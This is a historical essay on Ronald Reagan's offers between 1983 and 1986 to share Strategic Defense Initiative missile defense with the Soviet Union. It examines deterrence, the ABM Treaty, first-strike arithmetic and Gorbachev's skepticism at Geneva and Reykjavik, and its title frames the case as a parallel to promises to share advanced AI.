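# Reagan's offer to share missile defense with the Soviet Union, and what it implies for promises to share advanced AI

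## Why a missile shield looked like a threat

Between 1983 and the end of his presidency in January 1989, Ronald Reagan repeatedly said that the United States would share a defense against nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union, its main adversary. The defense did not exist, but the United States hoped to develop it through a research program called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars". Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, told Reagan at their summit in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986 that he did not believe the offer. Companies and governments working on advanced artificial intelligence now make similar promises to share a capability that nobody has yet, and Reagan's offer is a well-documented example of how a rival responds to such a promise.

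Moscow's objection to a device that only shoots down missiles stemmed from how the two countries kept from attacking each other.

### Deterrence and the first strike

Reagan (1983) told American television viewers in *Address on Defense* that deterrence means making sure that anyone who thinks about attacking concludes that the risks outweigh the gains. With nuclear weapons, the risk is retaliation. In the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a secret directive on how officials should talk about the program, Reagan said American policy had assumed for twenty years that neither side would attack if each could answer any attack by inflicting losses far greater than anything the attacker could win.

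The threat of retaliation only works if enough weapons survive an attack to carry it out. A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used, and a country that could succeed at one would have little to fear from retaliation. Reagan told his viewers that the Soviets already had enough accurate warheads to destroy virtually all American missiles on the ground. That left the submarines and bombers, which many analysts thought were enough. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, records their view that with thousands of fairly safe warheads on submarines and bombers, neither side had much reason to strike first, even in a bad crisis. Strategists call this crisis stability.

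A missile shield weakens the other side's ability to retaliate. Washington and Moscow accepted this when they signed the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), usually known as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty or ABM Treaty. In its preamble, the two governments said that limits on missile defense would help curb the race in offensive weapons and lower the risk of nuclear war. An obvious response to a rival's shield is to build more missiles.

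Each side therefore gave up any defense of its whole territory. It could keep two local sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site, and the Soviets kept theirs around Moscow. Under Article V, both sides also agreed not to develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Either could leave the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States left in June 2002, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

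In Article IX, each side agreed not to transfer missile defenses to other states. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972), which the two delegations settled alongside the treaty, extended the ban to blueprints and technical descriptions. The text makes no exception for the other signatory. Read literally, the treaty required an American president to get Moscow's agreement to an amendment before giving it a working shield.

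### What Reagan announced

Reagan spent most of his address of 23 March 1983 arguing for the defense budget. Near the end, he asked what it would be like if the United States could destroy missiles before they landed, so that people's security did not rest on the threat of retaliation. He called on the scientists who had invented nuclear weapons to make them "impotent and obsolete", and said the task would probably take decades and might not be finished before the end of the century. That night he ordered only an effort to define a long-term research program, consistent with the ABM Treaty. He did not offer to share missile defense with the Soviet Union until later.

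In his speech proposing missile defense, Reagan conceded that defensive systems raise problems. If a country pairs them with offensive ones, he said, others can see them as "fostering an aggressive policy", which nobody wanted. Later in the speech, he said the United States sought neither military superiority nor political advantage, but he did not explain how the problem would be resolved. He also promised to preserve the nuclear deterrent while the research went on and to modernize the offensive forces behind it. His plan therefore meant pairing defensive and offensive systems for decades, despite the concern he had raised.

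Two years later SDI was still research. In a May 1985 directive, Reagan told officials to stress that he had not decided to go beyond research, that the first decisions on development might come in the early 1990s, and that it was too early to speculate about what kind of system might work. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed possible weapons, including lasers, particle beams and projectiles, for attacking missiles at each stage of flight from launch to re-entry. No known law of physics ruled out such a layered system, but many of the technologies had to improve by factors of ten or more, and most analysts thought the software would be a monumental job. The office could not estimate feasibility or cost without an official design, but it judged that a defense able to save nearly all American cities from an unrestricted Soviet attack did not appear feasible.

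One might think that this should have reassured Moscow. A leaky shield was in some ways the more worrying kind.

### The arithmetic of a leaky shield

In a simplified example, two sides, a leader and a follower, each have 1,000 warheads. The leader expects to have a shield first and asks the follower to rely on its promise. The leader then builds a shield that stops 90 percent of incoming warheads, which is far better than anything that existed in the 1980s.

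If the follower fires all 1,000 of its warheads first, the shield stops 900 and the other 100 land, which is enough to end the leader as a functioning country. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack. If the leader instead fires first at the follower's missiles and destroys 900 of the warheads, the follower can fire back with only the remaining 100. The shield stops 90 of them and 10 land.

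Without the shield, the same first strike would have brought 100 warheads in return, and the follower had been counting on those 100 to deter an attack. With the shield, ten would get through, which would still be the worst day in the leader's history. A constant 90 percent interception rate is probably too low for retaliation, which should be easier to stop than a planned, coordinated first strike because it comes from whatever a damaged force can still launch.

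The follower can make the same calculation as the leader. In a crisis, it sees that its missiles will deliver 100 warheads if it fires now and 10 if it waits, so it has a reason to fire now. The Office of Technology Assessment said that a large American lead in defense could make the Soviets fear an American first strike, and that this fear could push them toward a strike of their own. It also said that an American lead should add to stability if the Soviets were sure that American policy would never permit a first strike. But that would require a great deal of trust, and a follower that trusted the leader that much would have little need for a promise to share.

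Sharing the shield would leave both countries with a reason to strike first. If each side put it over its cities, the leader's position would stay the same. It would take 100 warheads if the follower fired first, and 10 if it struck the follower's silos first. Without a shield, the follower would take 100 warheads in return even after a successful first strike. With one, it would take 10. Any one attack would do less damage than it would with no shields at all, but each country would now take 10 warheads instead of 100 after striking first, and each would know that it could take 100 if it waited.

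| Situation | Warheads landing on the leader if the follower fires first | Warheads landing on the leader if the leader fires first |
|---|---|---|
| No shields | 1,000 | 100 |
| Only the leader has a shield | 100 | 10 |
| Both have shields, over cities only | 100 | 10 |
| Both have shields, over cities and silos | 100 | 90 |
| Neither side has missiles | 0 | 0 |

When both sides have shields, the follower's figures are the same with the roles reversed.

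The 90 in the table is the best argument for sharing. If the follower's shield also covers its silos, only 100 of the leader's 1,000 warheads get through, and they destroy at most 100 of the follower's single-warhead missiles. The follower fires the other 900, and 90 land. Striking first therefore reduces the number that land only from 100 to 90, too small a gain to justify starting a war. The Office of Technology Assessment reached the same view without using these numbers. It expected crisis stability to be quite high if both sides could protect most of their silos and only some of their cities, and it saw the worst danger in defenses that could protect silos or cities but not both. Two countries building defenses from nothing might have to pass through that dangerous stage, and it might last years.

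Two more facts make the 90 hard to rely on. First, missiles often carry several warheads. If the follower's 1,000 warheads sit on 100 missiles, 100 well-spread hits could destroy nearly the whole force. Second, the leader can attack the shield itself. If it can blind or destroy the follower's satellites in the opening minutes, the silos are undefended and the 90 falls back to 10. The Office of Technology Assessment called the situation extremely unstable if each side's space-based shield were vulnerable only to the other side's shield, because whoever attacked first might substantially disarm the other.

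The administration took the point about vulnerability seriously. In February 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, set two tests for any missile defense, and the May directive adopted them. The defense had to survive a direct attack, and expanding it had to cost less than the extra missiles needed to overwhelm it.

Two studies from RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US military, show how much the effect of missile defenses on stability depends on whether the defenses could survive an attack. In *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, Kent and DeValk (1986) calculated that the superpowers could move to strong nationwide defenses without a period in which either had a great incentive to strike first, provided that the defenses were highly survivable. Four years later, in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler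 (1990) concluded that a nationwide defense on either side, in competition with the other's offensive forces, generally erodes stability, which they judged to be robust at the time. The results are compatible, but the more hopeful one depends on a level of survivability that no one in the 1980s could show a real system would have.

So sharing missile defense does not solve the problem by itself while the missiles remain. It can help if the shields are hard to destroy and protect the right targets, but it can also make both countries afraid when only one was before.

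### If the missiles go first

The order of events matters more than the sharing. If both sides scrap their missiles before either switches on a shield, neither has missiles to launch in a first strike or to lose in one. Bombers and cruise missiles might remain, but they are slow and give hours of warning. The shield then serves as insurance against cheating, because a country that had hidden 10 warheads could expect only one to land. A follower that never received the promised shield would lose much less than if both sides had kept their missiles, although it would still have to worry that the leader might rebuild its own while protected by a shield.

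American policy leaned toward this order without committing to it. Nitze's plan of February 1985 was to cut offensive weapons radically over ten years, then shift gradually toward defenses, and then perhaps eliminate nuclear arms. Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, was not sure the plan was coherent. In a private note a week later, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reprints, he called reconciling SDI with deep cuts the central problem of the coming negotiations, and wrote that both were "articles of faith with the President". The Soviets were arguing that they would have to build more missiles if SDI went ahead. The Office of Technology Assessment thought they would probably refuse cuts as long as they expected an American shield, and noted that no one had yet worked out in any detail what an agreement to phase in defenses would contain.

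As long as the missiles remained, the Soviets' main legal protection was the ABM Treaty, and in October 1985 the Americans disagreed among themselves about what it allowed. Earlier administrations had taken Article V to permit laboratory research on space-based defenses but to ban developing or testing them. But the 1972 delegations had also agreed, in Statement D, that if systems using "other physical principles" appeared in the future, specific limits on them would be a matter for discussion. On 6 October Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty therefore permitted the development and testing of such systems and barred only their deployment. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a memorandum he sent McFarlane the next day, Nitze called the law ambiguous. He wrote that the Soviets had resisted American proposals for strict controls on futuristic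 systems, which favored the new reading, but that SDI as planned did not need it and insisting on it would start a fight with Congress, the allies and Moscow. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, told the press that the new reading made the treaty "a dead letter", as the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. On 11 October, in the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), Reagan called the broader reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrower one, on condition that the program went on getting the support it needed. This did constrain the program. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, later complained, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, that one SDI test had started out as an interception and was "now redesigned to miss". But Reagan had said he was free to drop the restraint, and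 a year later, at Reykjavik, he and Gorbachev argued over the word "laboratory".

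## What Reagan promised in public and in letters

The benefit of sharing missile defense depended on what the United States handed over and whether the missiles had already been eliminated. Reagan's wording on both points changed several times between 1983 and 1986.

### From a possibility to an offer

Two days after the speech that launched SDI, reporters asked Reagan about the Soviet charge that he was speeding up the arms race. According to the Reagan Library's transcript (1983), he said that an answer to the missile might come "maybe 20 years down the road", and that whoever was president by then could ask why the world should not dispose of its nuclear weapons. He did not mention sharing the defense with the Soviet Union.

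Reagan discussed sharing on 29 March, when a reporter suggested that the plan would be destabilizing. He replied that a future president would have both the missiles and a defense against them, and could follow any of several courses (Reagan Library, 1983). "He could offer to give that same defensive weapon to them", to prove that nobody needed the missiles any longer, or he could propose that both sides scrap their missiles. This is barely a promise, because Reagan was describing something a successor might do. That successor would also be making the choice while holding both missiles and a shield, the combination that Moscow had most reason to fear.

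The reporter then asked about sharing the research data, which the United States could do much sooner. Reagan said he hadn't given that any thought, but that it was worth looking at. He had just told reporters that the defense budget already contained about a billion dollars for research, some of which would go to the new program. He was thus readier to discuss giving away a future weapon than sharing the research that might lead to it.

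By October 1984 Reagan had turned the possibility into an offer. In his televised debate with Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, he described showing the Soviets a working defense, offering to give it to them, and asking them to join in getting rid of all nuclear weapons. Mondale objected to handing the Soviet Union America's most advanced technology. A year later, in an interview with Soviet journalists shortly before the Geneva summit, Reagan added that the United States would make the defense available to others and would not deploy it until it had eliminated its own offensive missiles. If the United States had kept that pledge, it would never have held ballistic missiles and a nationwide shield at the same time, which would have removed most of the first-strike problem. But the pledge rested on Reagan's word. He had to leave office by January 1989, and his own officials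 expected no decision on developing a system before the early 1990s.

Reagan also could not say what he was offering to share. In January 1985, he said "We don't even know what kind of a weapon" it would be, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Reagan Sees Hope for Sturdier Peace*.

### The letter of July 1986

On 25 July 1986 Reagan sent Gorbachev a private letter that turned the offer into a proposed treaty. The White House announced the letter the same day but would not discuss its content, because it thought a confidential dialogue was more likely to succeed (Reagan Library, 1986). Days later Reagan told a group of young people that his proposals were "responsive to Soviet concerns" but gave no details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Letter to Soviets Was 'Responsive'*.

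The intended wording appears in a White House directive, *Consultations on a Response to General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), held by the Reagan Library. Although it is dated 31 July, Reagan writes in it of a letter he has yet to send, so it is better evidence of what he meant to propose than of the exact text Gorbachev read. Under the draft terms, a side that decided to deploy an advanced defense would have to "share the benefits of such a system with the other", provided that both agreed to eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles. The two governments would have up to two years to negotiate the details. The word "benefits" was a change from a June summary of Reagan's position, reprinted by the State Department, in which each side would share "its ABM system" once jointly witnessed tests showed that it worked.

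Reagan made the scheme public two months later, in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September (*Reagan's Text*, the Los Angeles Times transcript). He said the United States would sign an agreement on defenses at once if the two sides could agree on radical cuts in offensive weapons. Through 1991, both sides would do only the research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty permitted. After that, a side that decided to deploy defenses would have to propose a plan "for sharing the benefits of strategic defense" and scrapping offensive ballistic missiles. If two years of talks produced no agreement, either side could deploy on six months' notice.

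A treaty fixed one weakness of the earlier offers, since it would bind the presidents who came after Reagan. But it required little of the deploying side. The July draft required that side to share once both had agreed to give up their missiles, while the September speech required it only to offer a plan. It could offer a plan the other side was sure to refuse, wait two years, and then deploy alone while keeping its own missiles, and the other side could not stop it. Reagan set no minimum for the plan and named nobody to judge whether it was fair. On the fastest timetable, the deploying side would present its plan in January 1992, the talks would end in January 1994, and deployment could begin that July.

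The Soviet Union would also have lost legal protection by accepting the offer. The ABM Treaty had no end date, and a country needed extraordinary grounds to leave it. Under the new treaty, a failed negotiation would be enough. Secretary of State George Shultz saw the seven years of non-deployment offered in the July letter as an American concession, and he later reminded Reagan of that offer, according to minutes printed by the State Department. A Soviet reader could just as well see the same clause as setting the date on which the ban expired. Reagan's own advisers disagreed about what he was proposing. In September his national security adviser, John Poindexter, told him that the staff understood him to want an agreement and a treaty, while Weinberger thought he wanted one larger treaty (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*).

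Reagan told the General Assembly that the cuts he wanted, ideally half of each arsenal, would be additional insurance that SDI could not support a first strike. Whether they would be depends on which weapons are cut. In the example of the two sides with 1,000 warheads each, suppose both cut to 500 and a first strike still destroys 90 percent of the follower's force. The follower can then fire back with 50 warheads instead of 100, and the leader's shield lets through five instead of ten, so an even cut makes a leaky shield more useful to an attacker. Reagan's argument works if the cuts fall mainly on the accurate, multi-warhead missiles that make a successful first strike possible, and he did want to concentrate on ballistic missile warheads. But the follower would have needed to see the list of weapons to be cut before the percentage could reassure it.

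### The order of steps in October 1986

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. The next evening Reagan described the talks on television in his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), which the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media reproduces. He described two American proposals that differed on sharing missile defense.

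Reagan said he had proposed on the Saturday that the United States continue its research. The two countries would immediately sign a treaty allowing Soviet observers to watch the tests once testing began. If the defense proved practical, both sides would eliminate their offensive missiles, "and then we would share the benefits of advanced defenses".

During the research, the follower receives nothing while the leader gets further ahead. The follower is then allowed to observe tests. Its observers can see whether an interceptor hits its target and report home on the program's progress, but they don't learn how to build an interceptor, and a successful test might alarm Moscow more than a rumor of one. Next, the follower gives up all its offensive missiles, which it would otherwise use to overwhelm the shield, before it receives any protection.

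The leader scraps its own missiles at the same stage, so a broken promise would harm the follower much less than under the offer of March 1983. The exchange is still uneven, because once all the missiles are gone, only the leader has a working defense, and the follower must rely on the leader's promise to share it. If the leader decides not to share, the follower has already given up its main means of making the leader reconsider.

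Reagan argued that a world without missiles would still need a missile defense, because somebody might cheat or a madman might build new ones. He compared it to keeping gas masks after the nations had outlawed poison gas. If this reasoning justifies the leader having a defense on the day the missiles are eliminated, it equally justifies the follower having one on the same day. Under Reagan's sequence the follower would get its defense later, and he did not say how much later.

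On Sunday, according to the same address, the Americans proposed a ten-year schedule. In the first five years, both sides would cut all their strategic nuclear arms by half, including bombers and air-launched cruise missiles. In the next five, they would eliminate their remaining ballistic missiles. The United States would continue research, development and testing within the limits of the ABM Treaty. After ten years it could deploy a defense, "at the same time permitting the Soviets to do likewise".

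The promise to share is missing here. Permission to deploy a defense is worth only as much as the system a country has built for itself. Reagan thought the Soviet system might be worth a lot. He told his viewers that the Soviets had devoted far more resources to missile defense than the United States had, and for much longer. If they really were ahead, they would have had little use for American designs. But if SDI was as far beyond Soviet reach as its supporters hoped, the Soviet Union would have scrapped its ballistic missiles by 1996 in return for a right it could not use. Weinberger still seems to have thought that sharing was part of the package. In the later minutes, he complained that the United States had offered ten years of non-deployment "plus sharing, and were scorned".

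The next day Reagan restored the offer to share and widened it. In *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session With Broadcast Journalists*, Reagan (1986) said that he had offered Gorbachev a binding treaty and that the side that reached testing first would invite the other to watch. Once the offensive weapons were gone, he said, "this defensive system" would go to all who felt a need for it or wanted it. Sharing it that widely would have conflicted with the ABM Treaty's ban on transfers to other states.

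| Version | What would be shared | When | On what condition | At what price to the Soviets | Who was bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks, 29 March 1983 | The defensive weapon; no decision on research data | Once it exists | A future president chooses to | Unstated | Nobody |
| Debate, October 1984 | A demonstration, then the weapon | Once it exists | The Soviets join talks on disarmament | All nuclear weapons, on both sides | Reagan, by his word |
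| Interview, autumn 1985 | The system | Once research succeeds | The US scraps its offensive missiles before it deploys | Unclear | Reagan, by his word |
| Draft of the July 1986 letter | The benefits | When one side decides to deploy | Both agree to eliminate ballistic missiles | All ballistic missiles | The deploying side, by treaty |
| UN speech, 22 September 1986 | A plan for sharing the benefits | After 1991, when one side decides to deploy | Agreement within two years, or either may deploy | Radical cuts first, then all ballistic missiles | The deploying side, by treaty |
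| Address, 13 October 1986: Saturday proposal | Test observation, then the benefits | Observation at testing; benefits after the missiles go | The defense proves practical | All offensive missiles | Both, by treaty, on observation; unclear on sharing |
| Address, 13 October 1986: Sunday proposal | Nothing; each side may deploy its own | After ten years | Both have eliminated ballistic missiles | Half of strategic arms, then all ballistic missiles | Both, by agreement |
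| Remarks, 14 October 1986 | Test observation, then the system | Observation at testing; the system after the weapons go | The defense works | All offensive weapons | Whichever side succeeds first, by treaty |

### The system or its benefits

Reagan tended to talk about giving the Soviets the system when he answered questions, but the prepared texts he read or signed offered them its benefits. In October 1986 he switched from one to the other overnight, between a scripted address and a press session. The evidence is only a handful of statements, but it suggests that Reagan and the people who drafted for him had slightly different promises in mind.

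A country that receives the technology can build, run and repair its own shield. Sharing the "benefits" could mean that too, or it could mean that the United States would keep control of the satellites and promise to shoot down missiles heading for Soviet cities. In that case the protection would last only as long as the Americans left it switched on, and they would be most likely to switch it off during a crisis with the Soviet Union, when Moscow would need it. Reagan did not say in the United Nations speech or in either October statement which arrangement he meant. Nor did he say who would pay for a Soviet shield, or who would decide that the defense was "practical" and so set off the rest of the sequence.

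Reagan made the offer to American voters, Soviet journalists and the United Nations, and he kept making it after Mondale attacked it in front of a national audience. The offer was deliberate, and dropping it would have done him some political damage. But his public statements don't establish whether he would have gone through with it, since a president who did not intend to share the shield could have made the same speeches. Sharing would also have required a successor to order the release of the designs and officials to carry out the order, and Reagan's words are even weaker evidence of what they would have done.

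Reagan judged Soviet promises by Soviet actions. At the United Nations he said it was hard for the United States to accept Soviet assurances of peaceful intent while 126,000 Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan. In his television address after Reykjavik, he said that Americans put far less weight on what leaders say at meetings than on what they do afterwards: "we're all from Missouri -- you got to show us". He called SDI America's insurance policy in case the Soviets broke their commitments, but he offered the Soviets no similar protection in case the United States decided not to share it.

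## What the two leaders said to each other at Geneva and Reykjavik

Reagan made the offer to share missile defense to Gorbachev in person, at Geneva in November 1985 and at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev usually did not respond to it. He challenged it directly twice, both times by pointing to things the United States already refused to share.

Officials on both sides took notes. The Americans wrote theirs up afterward as memoranda of conversation, which are summaries mostly in indirect speech. Gorbachev's words in these memoranda passed through an interpreter and then a note-taker. A Soviet transcript of the Reykjavik talks came out in Moscow in 1993.

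### Geneva, November 1985

On the afternoon of 19 November, Gorbachev told Reagan that, according to scientists, any shield could be pierced, so a shield made sense only against a retaliatory strike. According to the American notes in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1985), he also warned that Moscow would not cooperate in a plan to gain superiority over it. He said that if SDI went ahead, there would be no cuts in offensive weapons and the Soviet Union would respond.

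Reagan answered that if the technology worked, the two countries should share it, and that neither side should deploy it until the other did. Taken literally, that last condition would have let Moscow block the American shield by never building its own. Reagan did not repeat the condition at Reykjavik.

The two leaders then went for a walk. While they were gone, Georgy Korniyenko, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, asked whether the next president would reason as Reagan did. By then the weapons would exist, he said, and they would have their own logic. He called it naive to expect an American administration in 10 or 15 years to behave as Reagan's said it would.

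Secretary of State Shultz replied that Soviet scientists could visit American laboratories to see what was going on. He also argued that if only one side had a defense, the other would be alarmed, and that the United States did not want the resulting instability any more than the Soviet Union did. McFarlane, the national security adviser, called Korniyenko's question reasonable and conceded that no administration could bind future ones. He asked the Soviets to judge by the record, saying that both sides had kept observing an arms agreement after its scheduled expiration, when nothing obliged them to.

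McFarlane did not name the agreement, but his description fits the SALT limits of the 1970s on long-range offensive weapons. Six months later, in May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe those limits. At Reykjavik he blamed Soviet violations. Whether or not that complaint was justified, the American restraint that McFarlane had offered as evidence ended while Reagan was still in office.

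The next morning Gorbachev said he did not know what lay behind the American position. According to the notes of that session in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1985), he worried that Washington believed it was ahead in the technology and information systems that space weapons would need. He called this belief an illusion, but said it might lead the Americans to think they could gain military superiority, or even the ability to launch a first strike, and that the Soviet Union had to plan for the worst case.

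Reagan made the offer at least seven times in the 70 minutes. Sometimes he offered to share the defensive system, sometimes the research, and once the "findings". At one point Gorbachev asked, with some emotion, why Reagan would not believe him when he said the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan replied that no individual could tell the American people to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defense. Gorbachev then questioned whether Reagan was sincere about sharing, since the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. Reagan was asking Gorbachev to rest his country's safety on another leader's word, which Reagan had just declined to do himself.

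Later Reagan asked whether his willingness to share addressed Soviet suspicions. Gorbachev said he had already given the Soviet assessment. When Reagan asked whether sharing the findings was a fair deal, Gorbachev asked him not to treat the Soviets as "simple people".

Gorbachev had another objection, which would have remained even if Reagan's promise was sincere. He said that weapons built to hit missiles from space could also hit targets on the ground, and that Moscow could never be sure what they were for. If both countries had such weapons, each would have the other's overhead. He was willing to open laboratories to inspection, but only after the two sides had banned the development of space weapons.

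### Saturday at Reykjavik

In Iceland, Gorbachev proposed a package under which both sides would halve their strategic weapons and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. They would also promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and would keep work on space weapons inside laboratories during that time.

Reagan called the package encouraging but rejected the part on missile defense, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the morning of 11 October. He proposed the treaty he would describe on television two days later, with observers at the tests. He said it would supersede the ABM Treaty, and that if a system proved practical, the United States "would be obligated to share it". He added that signing now would bind their successors.

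This answered Korniyenko's question better than McFarlane had. But the new treaty would begin by overriding the ABM Treaty, which already bound both countries, and Gorbachev objected to this immediately. He said the Soviets wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty and the Americans wanted to destroy it. He did not mention sharing. When Reagan argued that a first strike would be impossible because the missiles would be gone before anyone deployed SDI, Gorbachev replied that they had already discussed this in Geneva and that the Soviets had been considering it for a year.

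Reagan read much of his afternoon presentation from a paper, and his wording followed the same pattern as in public. In the prepared text, he offered to sign a treaty now to "share the benefits" of missile defense in conjunction with the elimination of ballistic missiles. Later, speaking freely, he said of the defense itself, "We want all to have it". He asked whether the negotiations Gorbachev had in mind would cover sharing. Gorbachev said he would answer later.

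Gorbachev played down SDI's military importance. He said the Soviet Union did not fear a three-layered shield and would answer it by different, asymmetrical means. His difficulty was persuading his own people and his allies to start disarming while the ABM Treaty was being destroyed. He also said the Soviets would not pursue strategic defense themselves, which raises some doubt about how much he would have wanted an American shield, even as a gift.

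Gorbachev gave his answer on sharing in the last minutes. Reagan suggested that both sides go ahead with their own solutions, and that if the Soviets did better they could give the Americans theirs. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet solution would be different, not better. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he then said he was sorry but he could not take the president seriously on sharing. He said the United States was unwilling to give the Soviets oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", and that it would take a second American revolution for Washington to hand over its most advanced technology. He did not expect one, and preferred to rely on something more realistic.

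Reagan said he would give up the missile defense project himself if he thought its benefits would not go to others. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained. Reagan then turned to his lists of human rights cases, and the session ended.

Gorbachev argued that a government unwilling to share dairy equipment was unlikely to share its most advanced weapon. He may have exaggerated the export restrictions, but his argument did not depend on Reagan lying. His reference to a revolution suggests that he thought the obstacle was the American system of government and business, whatever this president wanted. Reagan replied by describing his own intentions, but he could cancel SDI only while he was in office, and the sharing would be due after he had left.

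### Sunday morning

Reagan tried a different argument the next day. He said the United States had proposed a binding treaty to share research that showed promise for defense, and that it would share the results "out of our own self-interest". He argued that if everyone had access to the technology, it would threaten nobody.

Shultz had said much the same to Korniyenko at Geneva. It was the best argument the Americans had, because a promise that its maker will want to keep needs no enforcement and little trust. But the argument holds only if a future American government would prefer stability to an advantage. Gorbachev had said at Geneva that he suspected Washington of wanting the advantage, so the argument could not reassure him unless he first gave up that suspicion.

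Gorbachev didn't respond to Reagan's offer to share missile defense. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that morning, Reagan went on to talk about mutual defenses and then turned to Shultz, who asked whether the ten-year pledge on the ABM Treaty was tied to the time needed to eliminate nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said it was, and that anyone serious about reducing nuclear weapons needed to reinforce the treaty. Shortly before Reagan spoke about sharing, Gorbachev had explained that once the two sides began cutting their weapons, each had to be certain that the other could not act behind its back.

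Later Shultz read out a list of questions for the negotiators, including one about how the two countries might move toward defenses together. Gorbachev interrupted to say that the Soviets did not recognize the concept. Deploying SDI was an American intention, he said, and the Soviet Union would not make such an arrangement possible. This refusal was broader than the one about milk factories. Sharing was part of a joint transition to defenses, and Gorbachev did not want that transition even if the Americans were honest about sharing.

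By lunchtime the leaders had settled most of the dispute over medium-range missiles, with Gorbachev accepting a limit of 100 warheads in Soviet Asia, but they had not agreed on anything about missile defense. Gorbachev first said the meeting could end there, then proposed another session that afternoon, and Reagan agreed.

### The closing session

The last session began at 3:25 and broke off for an hour at 4:30. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), each side started from its own draft. The American draft was the ten-year schedule that Reagan described on television the next evening. It kept testing within the ABM Treaty and required the complete elimination of ballistic missiles only. The Soviet draft also ran for ten years, but it eliminated all strategic arms and banned testing the space components of missile defenses in space, "except research and testing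 conducted in laboratories".

Reagan raised sharing once, before the break. He said that if the United States went ahead with a defense after ten years, it would make that defense available to the Soviets if they wanted it. Gorbachev responded by asking Reagan to look at the Soviet draft again.

Neither leader mentions sharing after the break, in either the American memorandum or the Soviet transcript, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*. Reagan came back with what he called his final effort and read it aloud. It kept the schedule for eliminating ballistic missiles by the end of 1996 and added a pledge not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years, but it had no clause on sharing. The text Shultz had read to Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, earlier that afternoon had none either. On Saturday morning Reagan had described sharing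 as a treaty obligation, but if Gorbachev had signed the American text on Sunday evening, the United States would not have had to share anything.

Gorbachev noticed a different omission and asked whether the Americans had left out the word "laboratory" on purpose. Reagan said they had. The two men then cleared up a confusion about which weapons would be eliminated in the second five years, and while doing so they agreed, in a few sentences, that they could eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev then returned to the missing word.

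Gorbachev said that if research and testing could go on anywhere, one side could do as it pleased while claiming to observe the treaty. The United States would spend the ten years developing a space-based defense while the Soviet Union destroyed its missiles, and people in Moscow would call him a fool. Reagan answered that scientists eventually have to test their lab work outdoors. He had also promised the American people not to give up SDI, and his critics on the right would say he had surrendered it.

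Gorbachev said that laboratory work could include mock-ups, prototypes and samples, but neither leader tried to define a laboratory. His demand on space-based weapons was close to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. The year before, Reagan had kept SDI within that reading as a matter of policy, but he would not accept a written ten-year commitment to it. He asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favor. Gorbachev said he could have understood a favor such as buying more American grain, but not this one. Reagan said they were throwing the agreement away over one word, Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle, and they gathered up their papers.

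### A promise due in 1996

During the argument, Reagan tried to make SDI sound less inevitable. In the Soviet transcript, he says that perhaps "the people who become the leaders at that time" will find the system too costly to deploy and give it up. In the American version, he says more bluntly, "We may not build SDI in the end," and doesn't mention future leaders.

Reagan meant this as reassurance, and in one respect it was. If nobody built a shield, neither country would have missiles or defenses at the end of 1996, and the Soviets would have lost little by not receiving one. A promise to share a system if it exists also doesn't require anyone to build it.

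The president at the end of 1996 would be whoever had won the 1992 election, and Reagan was saying that this person would weigh the costs and do what seemed best at the time. He said nothing to suggest that the same person would be any less free to decide about sharing, and the text he had just read out imposed no duty to share. If the United States could barely afford one shield, its leaders would also have good reason not to help provide a second.

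Before the break, Reagan had described a different scene for the same date. He and Gorbachev would return to Iceland, each bringing his country's last nuclear missile, and give a party for the whole world. Reagan would have left office by then, though neither man mentioned it. Reagan said he would be so old that Gorbachev wouldn't recognize him, and Gorbachev said he didn't know whether he would live another ten years.

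### How far to trust the notes

Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, published the American and Soviet records of all four Reykjavik sessions together. They found the two sets "remarkably congruent", with some differences in wording and detail but no direct contradictions. For Gorbachev's dairy remark, for example, the American note-taker wrote "milk factories", while Savranskaya and Blanton quote him as saying "milking machines". The records also differ in the last part of the closing session.

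| Moment | American memorandum | Soviet transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan refuses the laboratory limit | He will not destroy the possibility of proceeding with SDI | He tells Gorbachev "You're destroying all my bridges" to continuing it |
| Reagan says a madman might rebuild nuclear weapons | Gorbachev goes back to the laboratory | Gorbachev says he has heard about gas masks and maniacs "probably ten times already" |
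| Gorbachev tells Reagan how close he is to being a great president | Three steps away | Two steps away |
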